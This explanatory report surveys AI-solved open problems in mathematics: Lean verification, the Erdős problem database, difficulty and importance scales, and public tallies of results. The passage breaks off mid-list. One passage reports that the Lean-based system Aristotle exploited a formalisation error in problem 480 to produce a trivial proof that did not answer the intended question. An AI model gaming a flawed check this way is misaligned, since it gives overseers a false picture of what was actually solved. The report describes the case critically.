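# How significant are the open mathematical problems that AI has solved?

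## What it means for AI to solve an open problem

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question with no known published answer. One of the few famous ones was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and mathematicians tried for more than 160 years to prove. Most open problems get little attention. A specialist poses one in a paper, a few colleagues notice it, and nobody goes back to it. In late 2025, artificial intelligence systems, chiefly large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, began to answer questions that no person had answered, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A forgotten question and the Riemann hypothesis count equally in a tally of solved problems, so judging the significance of these results requires knowing which problems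 were solved and how much of the work the AI did.

### Proofs, counterexamples and bounds

Many open problems take the form of a conjecture, a statement that somebody believes but cannot prove. A proof derives the statement step by step from axioms and earlier theorems, so it covers every case, even when there are infinitely many. A refutation may need far less, since one failing case disproves a claim about all cases. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can check. Other counterexamples are infinite families of objects, and it can take a long proof to show that they have the required properties.

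In other problems, the goal is to find a quantity, such as a size, a count or a speed. When mathematicians can't find the exact value, they prove lower and upper bounds, which are values the quantity can't be below or above. The problem stays open while the two bounds differ. Raising a lower bound is progress, but whether it solves the problem depends on exactly what the question was.

### What a computer can check

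A proof in ordinary prose is only as reliable as the people who read it, and language models write false proofs as fluently as true ones. When AI answers to a set of research problems circulated in February 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt found most of those he looked at bogus, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Lean, a programming language for writing out proofs in full, is appealing for this reason. A computer tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

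Translating a proof into Lean can take an enormous amount of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof about the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's standard library (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. Somebody has to translate the question into code, and a mistake in the translation can turn a hard question into an easy one. The mathematical physicist John Baez reported one such case, in which Aristotle, a Lean-based AI system from the company Harmonic, exploited an error in the formalisation of problem 480 in a well-known collection. Aristotle found a trivial proof that was valid for the formal statement but did not answer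 the original question.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, gives four conditions for the proof to be correct: the formal statement must be right, the code must compile without errors, the theorem at the end of the code must be that same statement, and the proof must be valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared its final theorem with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, checked the steps. Only the first condition requires a judgement about meaning, and there the hypothesis had an advantage, because experts in number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib.

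Less famous problems seldom get that much attention. OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 covered 372 problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

### The Erdős problems

Much of the early evidence about AI and open problems comes from erdosproblems.com, a website that collects questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős posed thousands of questions in more than a thousand papers and in letters to colleagues. He often promised money for a solution, $10 or $25 for a minor question and sometimes thousands for one he thought important or difficult. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the site in early 2023 with a couple of hundred of these questions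 because he was tired of losing track of which had been answered. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom kept adding problems and worked out the most sensible reading where Erdős had been unclear. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where professors and hobbyists were soon correcting each other's arguments.

By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. They share a name but vary widely in importance and difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, many never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort, while others became central to whole subfields. Bloom had hoped from the start that modern methods would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard and interesting ones. When Epoch AI asked him to choose the unsolved problems he considered both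 significant and difficult, he picked 68, about a tenth of those unsolved. In late October Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI.

"Open" on the site means that Bloom and his contributors know of no solution, though one may already exist. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

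### Finding, helping and solving

AI's first role was to find existing solutions to problems that were still considered open. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT about it, and it pointed him to a paper with the answer. He and Mark Sellke, who was then on leave at OpenAI, later found solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven in the same way. These literature finds are useful because they recover forgotten proofs, but humans had already done the mathematics.

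AI can also assist a person doing the mathematics. The help may be slight, such as a piece of code or a list of references, or it may be the proof of a key step. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with two other mathematicians, two Google researchers and Google's language model on a problem from his own research, and said that the model "really did lead us to new ideas". It is unclear how to divide the credit in such a case.

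In an autonomous solution, the AI produces the mathematical content without mathematical hints from a person. A person still picks the problem and writes the prompt, and may do much more. Liam Price, a hobbyist who dropped out of college, would give a chatbot's proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticize, and repeat this until he had a workable proof. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with him, found that the model did badly when told the problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was.

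In January 2026 Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a winner of the Fields medal, the highest honour in mathematics, compared the Erdős solutions to date. He observed that the more the AI had done alone, the less difficult or novel the result tended to be. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. As AI's share of the work fell, the results went from modifications of existing proofs, to moderately complicated results from people and AI working together, to difficult research papers in which AI had done only secondary tasks.

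### An example: problem 728

Problem 728, the first Erdős problem that mathematicians accepted as solved fully autonomously by AI, fits this description well. Barreto and Price had one false start before it. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI proof for problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977.

The problem goes back to a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. Write n! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and suppose that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! without remainder. The problem is to determine how large the gap k = a + b − n can be. Taken literally, this is trivial, because if a equals n, the two expressions are identical whatever b is, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. Erdős must have meant to exclude such cases, but the wording on the website did not make clear how.

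*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle had formalized it in Lean. The proof settled one reading of the question, and after discussing what Erdős had intended, participants in the site's forum agreed to call it a partial result. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the reading the forum had settled on. The model replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. People initially thought this second version relied on a human observation, but Barreto explained that it did not. Tao vouched for the result as autonomous, and a forum member with a good record of finding old solutions searched for one and found none.

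The theorem requires both a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε between 0 and ½. Then, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many choices of a, b and n satisfy the divisibility condition with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s objects out of r. One number divides another exactly when no prime occurs more often in the first than in the second, so each prime can be checked separately. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, when m = 3, the sum in base 2 is 11 + 11 = 110, which has two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The task is therefore to find an m that produces many carries in every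 relevant base, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. The condition always holds for primes above 2k. For the other primes, the proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail for at least one prime and shows that, once M is large, there are too few of them to fill the interval, so some m must work.

The solution to problem 728 was a first for AI autonomy but a small advance in number theory. It gives a lower bound on how large the gap can be, and not the best one. Tao noticed that the same argument reaches gaps of about exp(c√(log n)) for a small constant c, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. The method was also close to known work. Carl Pomerance had used the same technique of counting carries to study the divisors of C(2m, m) in a 2015 paper. When forum members asked him about the new proof, he replied that a change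 to his own argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote it up. Within a week of the first solution, AI had also solved problems 729 and 401, both by modifications of the argument for 728.

### From October 2025 to November 2026

Larger results followed within months.

- October 2025: Sawhney and Sellke use ChatGPT to find published solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open.
- 4–6 January 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solve Erdős problem 728.
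- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which Quanta Magazine calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model.
- July 2026: AI settles the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when one can reverse a map given by polynomials.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI announces ten more results from a model named Astra, then unreleased, among them solutions to three Erdős problems.
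- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 papers on 372 open problems, as Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, reported.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, in what Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, described as likely more Lean code than people had ever written.

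In February 2026, between the second and third of these dates, Scientific American could still report that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". Any general statement about AI and mathematics from this period, including the three claims at issue here, needs a date.

Tao's observation of early 2026 is the basis for the claim that AI's successes cluster in the long tail, the many problems in a collection that few people have studied. djbinder (2026) argued in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 December 2026, that AI now solves central problems, those that experts regarded as important beforehand, at a high rate. The third claim, made by Litt in August 2026 and shared by others, is that solved problems are a poor measure of mathematical progress.

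The claims about the long tail and about central problems could both be true, each for the time it was made. Litt's claim is of a different kind, and more successes would not by themselves refute it. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at OpenAI, Litt (2026) assumed that AI will become robustly superhuman at mathematics and described a scenario in which mathematical progress still stalls, though he said he was not predicting this. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) granted that AI systems were already resolving major open questions on their own. The 25 Fields medallists whose declaration Tao (2026) published on 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, granted this too. They complained that AI companies, by treating open problems as a benchmark, were harming the science those problems were meant to serve.

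## How mathematicians grade difficulty and importance

Whether AI's successes lie in the long tail or among the central problems depends on how one grades a problem, and mathematicians have no agreed scale. In conversation they use "hard", "deep" and "important" more or less interchangeably. This did little harm while people were solving all the problems, for a reason Tao (2026) gives in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Solving a hard problem usually also produced a new technique, and a community of researchers formed around it, trained students in it and wrote the textbook. Mathematicians could therefore use one of these achievements as a proxy for the others. An AI system can produce a solution without the others, so it now matters which property people mean when they call a solved problem significant.

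### Five properties that vary separately

People arguing about AI and mathematics tend to conflate at least five properties. Difficulty is how far a problem lies beyond what experts can do with known techniques. Past effort is how much work people have put into the problem. Importance is how much other mathematics depends on the answer or would gain from it. Fame is how many people have heard of the problem. Novelty is how much the solution's ideas differ from what mathematicians already knew.

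A problem can be extremely difficult and have no other merit. In a Mastodon thread on 8 September, Tao (2026) gave the example of finding the digit of pi at position 10 to the power 10¹⁰. Writing down the position alone takes about ten billion digits, and no computer could come close to calculating the digit. Nobody is trying to, because the answer would have no bearing on any other question. Tao thinks most of the problems one could pose lead nowhere, or are so easy or so intractable that nobody would learn from attempting them.

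Past effort is the property that people most often guess at, usually from a problem's age, and the guess can be badly wrong. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Most of the problems it solved that were actually open had stood for several decades but turned out to be quite elementary. Problem 397, from 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam for high-school students hoping to join China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Presumably hardly any experts had worked on these problems. Mathematicians can also put a lot of effort into the wrong goal. Most believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was false, and the years spent trying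 to prove it are little evidence of how hard it is to find a counterexample.

A problem's fame doesn't always match its importance. The Collatz conjecture is very famous, but very little else in mathematics depends on it. It concerns a procedure a child can follow: take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that this always leads to 1. Feige's conjecture, an inequality in probability theory, is almost unknown outside its field, though specialists have cited it for years.

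A problem can also become important long after it is posed. Carl Friedrich Gauss had little interest in Fermat's Last Theorem as an isolated statement, because he could easily write down many others like it that nobody could prove or refute. Yet Feng and colleagues chose Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem as one of their two examples of a breakthrough of generational importance. The theorem became important because of the mathematics that people developed to prove it.

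A new answer can contain little that is novel. The AI proof for problem 728 was close to Pomerance's earlier work, though Tao noted that it was the first to address the question explicitly. Aletheia's calculation of "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry, was more novel. Few mathematicians have heard of eigenweights, but the agent found an elegant method from algebraic combinatorics that was unfamiliar to the people who had raised the question.

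Novelty also has degrees. In comments accompanying Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom distinguished filling gaps within existing mathematical knowledge from extending its boundary. Specialisation has left many gaps, and AI has proved very good at filling them. According to Epoch AI, even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 had applied known techniques. Developing a new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a further step.

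### Tao's long tail and the trade-off with autonomy

The best-known informal scheme is Tao's division of the Erdős problems into a small, extremely difficult core and a long tail, much of which is easy for any person or AI system that tries. This describes the collection well, but it puts difficulty, effort and interest on a single scale. A neglected problem might be very hard, and nobody knows until somebody tries it.

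On 14 January 2026, Tao described an "empirical tradeoff" between AI's autonomy and the difficulty or novelty of the work across four classes: (1) short autonomous solutions; (2) AI modifications of existing solutions, which could themselves be the work of an AI; (3) moderately complicated collaborations; and (4) difficult papers in which AI did only secondary tasks. In many Class 1 cases, people later found a published proof of a very similar result by a similar method.

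Tao drew these classes of solutions from the problems solved by mid-January. They were a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but not a law about what AI could do, and the trade-off held without a conspicuous exception for only about four months. In May, OpenAI's model found its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. The counterexample, which Epoch AI counts as an autonomous contribution, was neither short nor standard. Quanta Magazine quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers as writing that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction intimidating.

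### The difficulty landscape

By September, Tao (2026) was writing in the same Mastodon thread that AI tools had "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas of mathematics. Mathematicians had long used differences in difficulty to choose what to work on. A promising problem was slightly beyond current methods, hard enough that working on it would teach them something. If an AI system solves such a problem as easily as a routine one, difficulty no longer helps them judge which problems are worth trying. Tao compared the result to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, since there are infinitely many problems but good ones have become scarce.

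He also saw no clear frontier between the problems AI can solve and those it can't. Problems too hard for AI certainly exist, since difficulty has no upper limit and some questions are undecidable, meaning the accepted axioms can't settle them. But the technology changes too quickly for anyone to locate the frontier, and AI companies make this harder by refusing to disclose their failures. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) added that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation.

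On Tao's later account, one can't say even roughly which problems AI will solve next. AI may solve a celebrated conjecture while a less celebrated one nearby stays open, and difficulty for people is at best a rough guide to difficulty for AI. If problems instead lay on a line from easy to hard, AI should solve the easier ones first, and rough predictions would be possible.

### Epoch AI's four tiers

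Epoch AI needed something more exact for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research problems that is separate from its list of Erdős problems. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, reviewed them. Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers of notability:

- **Moderately Interesting.** Somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It bears on wider questions, though no major research programme treats it as a priority.
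- **Solid Result.** A strong specialist would be pleased to solve problems of this standard as a typical piece of work. The problem would probably get little attention outside its subfield.
- **Major Advance.** The median person in a broad area, such as number theory or graph theory, would take note, and would likely make time to understand at least an outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough.** The median mathematician in any area would want to know about the result, which would be a candidate for one of the best of the year in all of mathematics.

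The lowest tier requires that people have already tried to solve the problem, which would exclude much of the long tail. The higher tiers are based on the size of the audience. No tier is defined by difficulty or requires a new idea, although Epoch AI chose only problems that had resisted serious attempts.

A computer program must also be able to check any proposed solution. One problem in the pilot version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, is to find a polynomial with a certain property. A program can check a candidate quickly, but no known technique, including large-scale search, can find a polynomial that works. The checking requirement favours problems solved by finding a concrete object over those that need a general proof, so it excludes very many important questions. Romik pointed out that it would allow a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof. Epoch AI acknowledges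 that AI may also be especially good at problems whose solutions can be checked this way.

The board also had doubts about the grading. Bloom wrote that mathematical tastes differ widely, even on the board, and that the best they could hope for was a list in which every problem interests at least some mathematicians. He expected everyone to find a few entries baffling. Litt admitted that he did not care for some of the problems and was deferring to specialists. Solving several of the problems means improving an existing record, and Litt thought one could judge these only in retrospect, by whether the solution contained a new idea or merely used more computing power.

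Romik was more confident, calling the problems' open status a strong and honest signal of their difficulty. Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems suggest that open status alone is a weak signal, but Romik's claim is more plausible for this benchmark because someone had checked that at least two teams had tried each problem.

### Google DeepMind's two axes

Feng and colleagues graded finished results instead of open problems, and they rated who did the work separately from how significant it was. On their autonomy axis, H stands for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which the human and the AI both contributed something essential, and A for essentially autonomous work. A result still counts as H if a conversation with an AI system merely inspired a mathematician's key idea.

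The significance axis has five levels. Level 0 is for results that would suit an Olympiad or a student exercise. Level 1 is for new results that fall short of a professional research paper. Level 2 covers anything publishable in a respectable research journal. Level 3 is for major advances, which means publication in one of the five leading general journals. Level 4 is for landmarks such as Wiles's theorem or Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

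The team graded its own work modestly, putting four of its autonomous Erdős solutions at A0, another, for problem 1051, at A1, and the eigenweights paper at A2. As of March 2026, the team knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3.

Separating the axes is an improvement because it lets one test Tao's trade-off instead of assuming it. The significance axis is weak in the middle, though, because Level 2 covers the vast majority of papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor to extremely influential. Feng and colleagues made it that wide on purpose, to avoid ranking their peers, and warned the public not to read A2 as a sign that AI had reached the level of human mathematicians. The criterion also changes along the scale, from novelty for the bottom two levels to journals for the next two and influence for the top.

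### VibeMathed's score from 0 to 100

VibeMathed, a website that catalogues open problems solved with AI, scores each problem's significance from 0 to 100, based on how much mathematicians cared about it before anyone solved it. Under the site's published prompt for automatic scoring, a problem scores higher if it is widely cited, has decades of documented attempts, appears on a recognised list of problems, has consequences for other mathematics or is famous outside its subfield. Difficulty or age alone does not raise the score.

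The prompt fixes the scores of certain problems and places all others by comparison. The Riemann hypothesis has 100, in part because mathematicians have proved so many theorems that assume it is true. The Jacobian conjecture has 65. It was open from 1939 until an Anthropic employee disproved it with Claude Fable 5, as IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* (2026) describes. The unit distance conjecture has 40. Problem 1196, on sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, has 15, a typical numbered Erdős problem has 10, and conjectures generated by a computer program have about 5.

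Scores of this kind only rank problems, so an average of many scores has no clear meaning. The unit distance conjecture scores four times as high as a typical Erdős problem, but the method doesn't establish that it is four times as significant. The score also blends importance with fame and past effort. The Collatz conjecture gets about 80, well above the Jacobian conjecture, even though the scoring guidance describes Collatz as structurally isolated. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by language models, uses a similar mixture.

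### Three problems on four scales

VibeMathed itself scored the Riemann hypothesis and the unit distance conjecture, and Gowers's verdict supports Level 3 for the unit distance result. The other entries in the table are based on each scheme's published wording.

| Problem | Tao's classes, January 2026 | Epoch AI's tiers | Feng and colleagues' levels | VibeMathed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | Class 1: autonomous, short, standard technique | Probably below the lowest tier | A1 | About 10 |
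| Unit distance conjecture | None: autonomous, but difficult | Solid Result or Major Advance | A3 | 40 |
| Riemann hypothesis | None: far beyond "moderately complicated" | Breakthrough | C4 or A4 | 100 |

The three graded scales rank the problems in the same order and roughly agree about the top and bottom, but they disagree about the unit distance conjecture. VibeMathed gives it a score of 40, and its guidance describes problems with scores of 30 to 40 as known across one research community and invisible outside it, which is close to Epoch AI's wording for a Solid Result. Gowers's standard, the *Annals*, corresponds to a major advance. The ratings differ because Gowers was judging the answer, while VibeMathed scores the question, so nothing in the answer can raise its score. The answer brought algebraic number theory into a problem where nobody had successfully used it before, and four mathematicians,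 including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture of Erdős, about sums and products of real numbers.

Tao's classes fail for a different reason. They describe what had happened by January, and none of them covers an autonomous solution to a difficult problem.

### Scoring a problem as it stood before its solution

VibeMathed fixes a problem's score as of the moment before it was solved, so that knowledge of the solution doesn't change the judgment of how much the problem mattered. Press coverage of an AI proof can make an obscure question look important, and a short proof can make a serious question look trivial. Euler's conjecture about fifth powers stood for almost two centuries, but the counterexample fits on one line, so anyone who learns of both at once is likely to underrate the problem.

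Epoch AI has a stronger safeguard against hindsight because it assigns its tiers while the problems are still open. When two tiers seemed plausible, it chose the lower one because it thought downgrading a problem after someone solved it would be disappointing. Its tiers may therefore understate the significance of a solution. For problems that already have solutions, VibeMathed has to reconstruct earlier opinion, and the person or language model doing the scoring may already know the outcome.

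Freezing makes sense for importance and fame, which are facts about what mathematicians thought at a given date. It is harder to defend for difficulty, because a short elementary proof is evidence that the problem was easier than people had believed. Bloom observed that mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was and found out only when a surprisingly simple proof appeared. He allowed that the same might happen with some of the benchmark's problems.

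Any revised estimate of a problem's difficulty has to be based on the proof, however. If people downgrade a problem merely because an AI system solved it, the claim that AI solves only easy problems becomes true by definition. The elementary proofs that Aletheia found for old Erdős problems justify rating those problems as easier than before, but OpenAI's unit distance proof does not justify a similar downgrade, because experts found it formidable after reading it.

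## Public tallies of problems solved with AI

A significance score applies to one problem at a time, so seeing where AI's successes fall requires a list of them. Several people now keep public tallies, but they count quite different things. An entry may be a new proof, an old paper that a chatbot found, or a Lean version of a theorem that mathematicians have known for decades.

### Tao's wiki

Tao kept a wiki page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that listed AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It included partial results as well as full solutions, and had a separate category for results that AI found in the existing literature.

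In January 2026 Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reported that 15 Erdős problems had moved from open to solved since Christmas, and that 11 of the solutions credited AI. The wiki then listed eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself and six on which it had found earlier research and extended it. In February Scientific American, citing the wiki, reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column since October, mostly through literature searches. That number seems too high, because *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks changes to Bloom's database, shows that only 88 listed problems went from unresolved to resolved between the start of October and the end of February, with or without AI. The 100 probably included partial results, or problems that already had solutions when Bloom added them.

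The wiki's last counts run to 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey Tao co-wrote, uses these counts, taken from the page on 4 September, after updates had stopped. Quanta Magazine reported in August that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to get work done.

| What the AI did | Problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 57 | 61 |
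| Produced a result alongside existing literature | 24 | 25 |
| Built on existing literature | 37 | 38 |
| Worked together with people | 116 | 132 |
| Searched the literature | 77 | 84 |

One problem can appear in several rows, so the sum of the middle column is not the number of problems solved. Literature searches made up most of AI's help in February but only a quarter of these entries. Collaborations with people had become the largest group, and AI working alone accounted for 18%. The wiki listed formalisations separately, and they also outnumbered the entries for AI alone.

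Confidence in a top-row entry depends on how thorough the search for earlier work was. The search found no earlier solution to problem 728, but Sothanaphan pointed out that it could have missed one.

### VibeMathed

VibeMathed covers all of mathematics. Its editors add prominent results by hand and import solutions to Erdős problems from Tao's wiki. They import only full solutions and compare each with the problem's page on Bloom's site. Readers can also submit results, which the editors review before publishing. Every entry must cite a primary source that others can check. Because of the imports, adding VibeMathed's total to the wiki's would count many problems twice.

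The site sorts entries into three groups by how much the AI contributed. In the top group, the model produced the central proof or object. In the middle group, it supplied an essential step in a proof that people led. In the lowest group, it made a smaller but still material contribution, such as building the software for a search. The site excludes papers in which AI only polished the prose or drew the figures.

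A separate label describes how well the result has been checked. Two kinds of checking share the top level because they catch different mistakes: a Lean proof whose formal statement someone independent has compared with the original problem, and an endorsement by named experts who have no stake in the result. The next level is for results that Bloom's site or a similar tracker has accepted, or that VibeMathed has reproduced itself. Lean proofs whose statements nobody independent has examined rank below those. The last two labels are "unreviewed" and "contested". Contested entries stay on the list even if their authors withdraw them, so the site's total counts claims at very different stages of checking. The site records peer review separately from this scale, because journals work far more slowly than the results arrive.

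VibeMathed's first entry dates from July 2025. Its entries total 14 through the end of that year, 66 through March 2026, 258 through mid-year and 510 through 9 August. Nearly half of the 510 date from the last five weeks. The site apparently went online only in July 2026, so people added the entries for earlier months afterwards, and any results they missed would make the growth look steeper than it was. According to the site, its coverage is complete from November 2025.

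### Open problems in arXiv papers

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, started from papers instead of problems. They downloaded all 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 on arXiv, the server where mathematicians share work before journals review it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, filled in a questionnaire for each paper about what the authors said they had used AI for, which open problems they addressed, and what became of each problem. The model had to support its answers with word-for-word quotations. It relied on the authors' disclosures and did not assess the mathematics.

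Researchers disclosed some use of AI in 3,575 papers. In 1,712 of them the use was substantive, which usually meant help constructing a proof. Substantive use rose from 1.4% of all mathematics papers in March to 14.1% in August.

Those 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. The model labelled 510 of them fully resolved, 93 partly resolved, 103 still open and 11 unclear. Of the fully resolved records, 181 were refutations and the rest were proofs.

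Jin and colleagues warn that the labels only repeat what authors claimed, so the figure of 510 is not a count of open problems that AI solved. Their list of the 50 oldest resolved problems also has some odd entries. The oldest, dated 1913, is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Alexander Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, from the 1950s, is also listed. Both entries come from papers that used Aristotle, so the papers probably contain new Lean versions of old proofs. The sum-product conjecture appears twice because two papers addressed it. More than ten volunteers are checking a sample of the questionnaires by hand, but Jin and colleagues have not yet given an error rate.

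The data on the problems' ages is similarly patchy. Only 329 records have a date of origin, and these include problems that are still open. Problems from before 1990 account for 68 of the dated records, and problems from the 1990s for another 24. About one in nine, 36 in all, concern problems first posed in 2026, which few people can have had time to try. At least 50 of the 68 records of pre-1990 problems are labelled "fully resolved", about the same share as in the whole set. This is weak evidence that age makes no difference to AI, because authors tend to write papers about the problems they managed to solve.

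The Erdős tallies can't show how success varies across mathematics, because most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. Jin and colleagues surveyed every field and still found substantive AI use heavily concentrated in some of them. Combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements and structures, produced 10% of all the papers but 23% of those with substantive AI use. The analysis of partial differential equations, which describe phenomena such as heat and fluid flow, produced 9% of all the papers but 4% of those with substantive use. Combinatorics is also far ahead of number theory, algebraic geometry and probability in the open-problem records. VibeMathed's entries come mainly from combinatorics and number theory.

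It isn't clear how much of this reflects what AI is good at. Mathematicians in some fields may have adopted the tools sooner or be more willing to admit using them, and Jin and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. The Erdős collection also draws effort to the fields it covers. Fourteen of the 50 oldest resolved problems in the survey are explicitly connected with Erdős.

### Left to Solve

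The Left to Solve tally, which began in late November 2026, shows how much a total depends on the counting rule. Anyone can set an AI agent to work on a problem on the site, and a proof counts if Lean verifies it. On 26 November the site listed 57,410 open problems. It had accepted 368 Lean proofs, "mostly of known results", and listed none of the open problems as solved. Five days later, *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026), an IBTimes UK article about the site's creator, gave the number of solutions as 2,616.

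Most of those 2,616 are unlikely to be answers to open questions. Lean can only check a proof of a statement written in Lean, and on 26 November the site had Lean statements for only 1,939 of its open problems. Unless the site formalised hundreds more in five days, its agents could not have solved 2,616 open problems. The total also counts Lean proofs of known results, and the site offered 1,986 known results that still lacked one.

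### The Erdős database as a whole

Bloom's database shows how many problems are left, but doesn't keep a tally of AI successes. *Erdős problems in the AI era* compares snapshots of it from September 2025 to 17 October 2026. Over that period the resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, but the database also grew, and the number of unresolved problems went from 640 to 645.

Both are correct, because the list grew from 992 problems to 1,221. The number of resolved problems changed as follows:

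352 + 177 + 54 − 6 − 1 = 576

Here 177 is the number of changes from unresolved to resolved, and 54 is the number of problems that already had solutions when they joined the list. Six went back to unresolved, and one left the list. The unresolved problems changed by

640 − 177 + 6 + 176 = 645

where 176 is the number of newly added problems without a known solution. Bloom and his contributors added unsolved problems almost exactly as fast as people and AI systems resolved them.

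The additions also held down the resolved share, because fewer than a quarter of the new problems came with a solution, compared with more than a third of the original list. Without them, the share could have reached about 53%.

Sawhney and Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), counted 685 open problems among the 1,105 on the list on 31 October 2025, after a burst of additions. By early August 2026, the list had grown slowly to 1,217 problems, and the number still open had fallen to 652.

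It is harder to tell how much of the change is due to AI, because the tracker does not record who solved what. The 177 changes average roughly 13 a month, compared with between five and six from January 2024 to August 2025. AI is an obvious reason for the increase, but the site's new comment section had also brought in many volunteers. The pace did not rise as the models improved. The busiest months were October 2025 and January 2026, with 28 changes each, while June 2026 had three and August five. The easier problems may have run out. Some people had also lost interest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying once AI began to solve them. The tracker also dates a solution by when the database changed, which can be long after somebody found it.

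The share of resolved problems with a solution checked in Lean rose from under 1% in September 2025 to 54% (313 of 576) in October 2026, a much larger change than in the share of problems resolved.

### The highest significance score

The totals leave significance out, but VibeMathed also scores each problem. The highest score for a problem solved with AI rose six times between May and November 2026:

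- 11 May: 37, for a problem posed by the French mathematician Michel Talagrand, with GPT-5.5 Pro.
- 20 May: 40, for the unit distance conjecture, with an unnamed OpenAI model.
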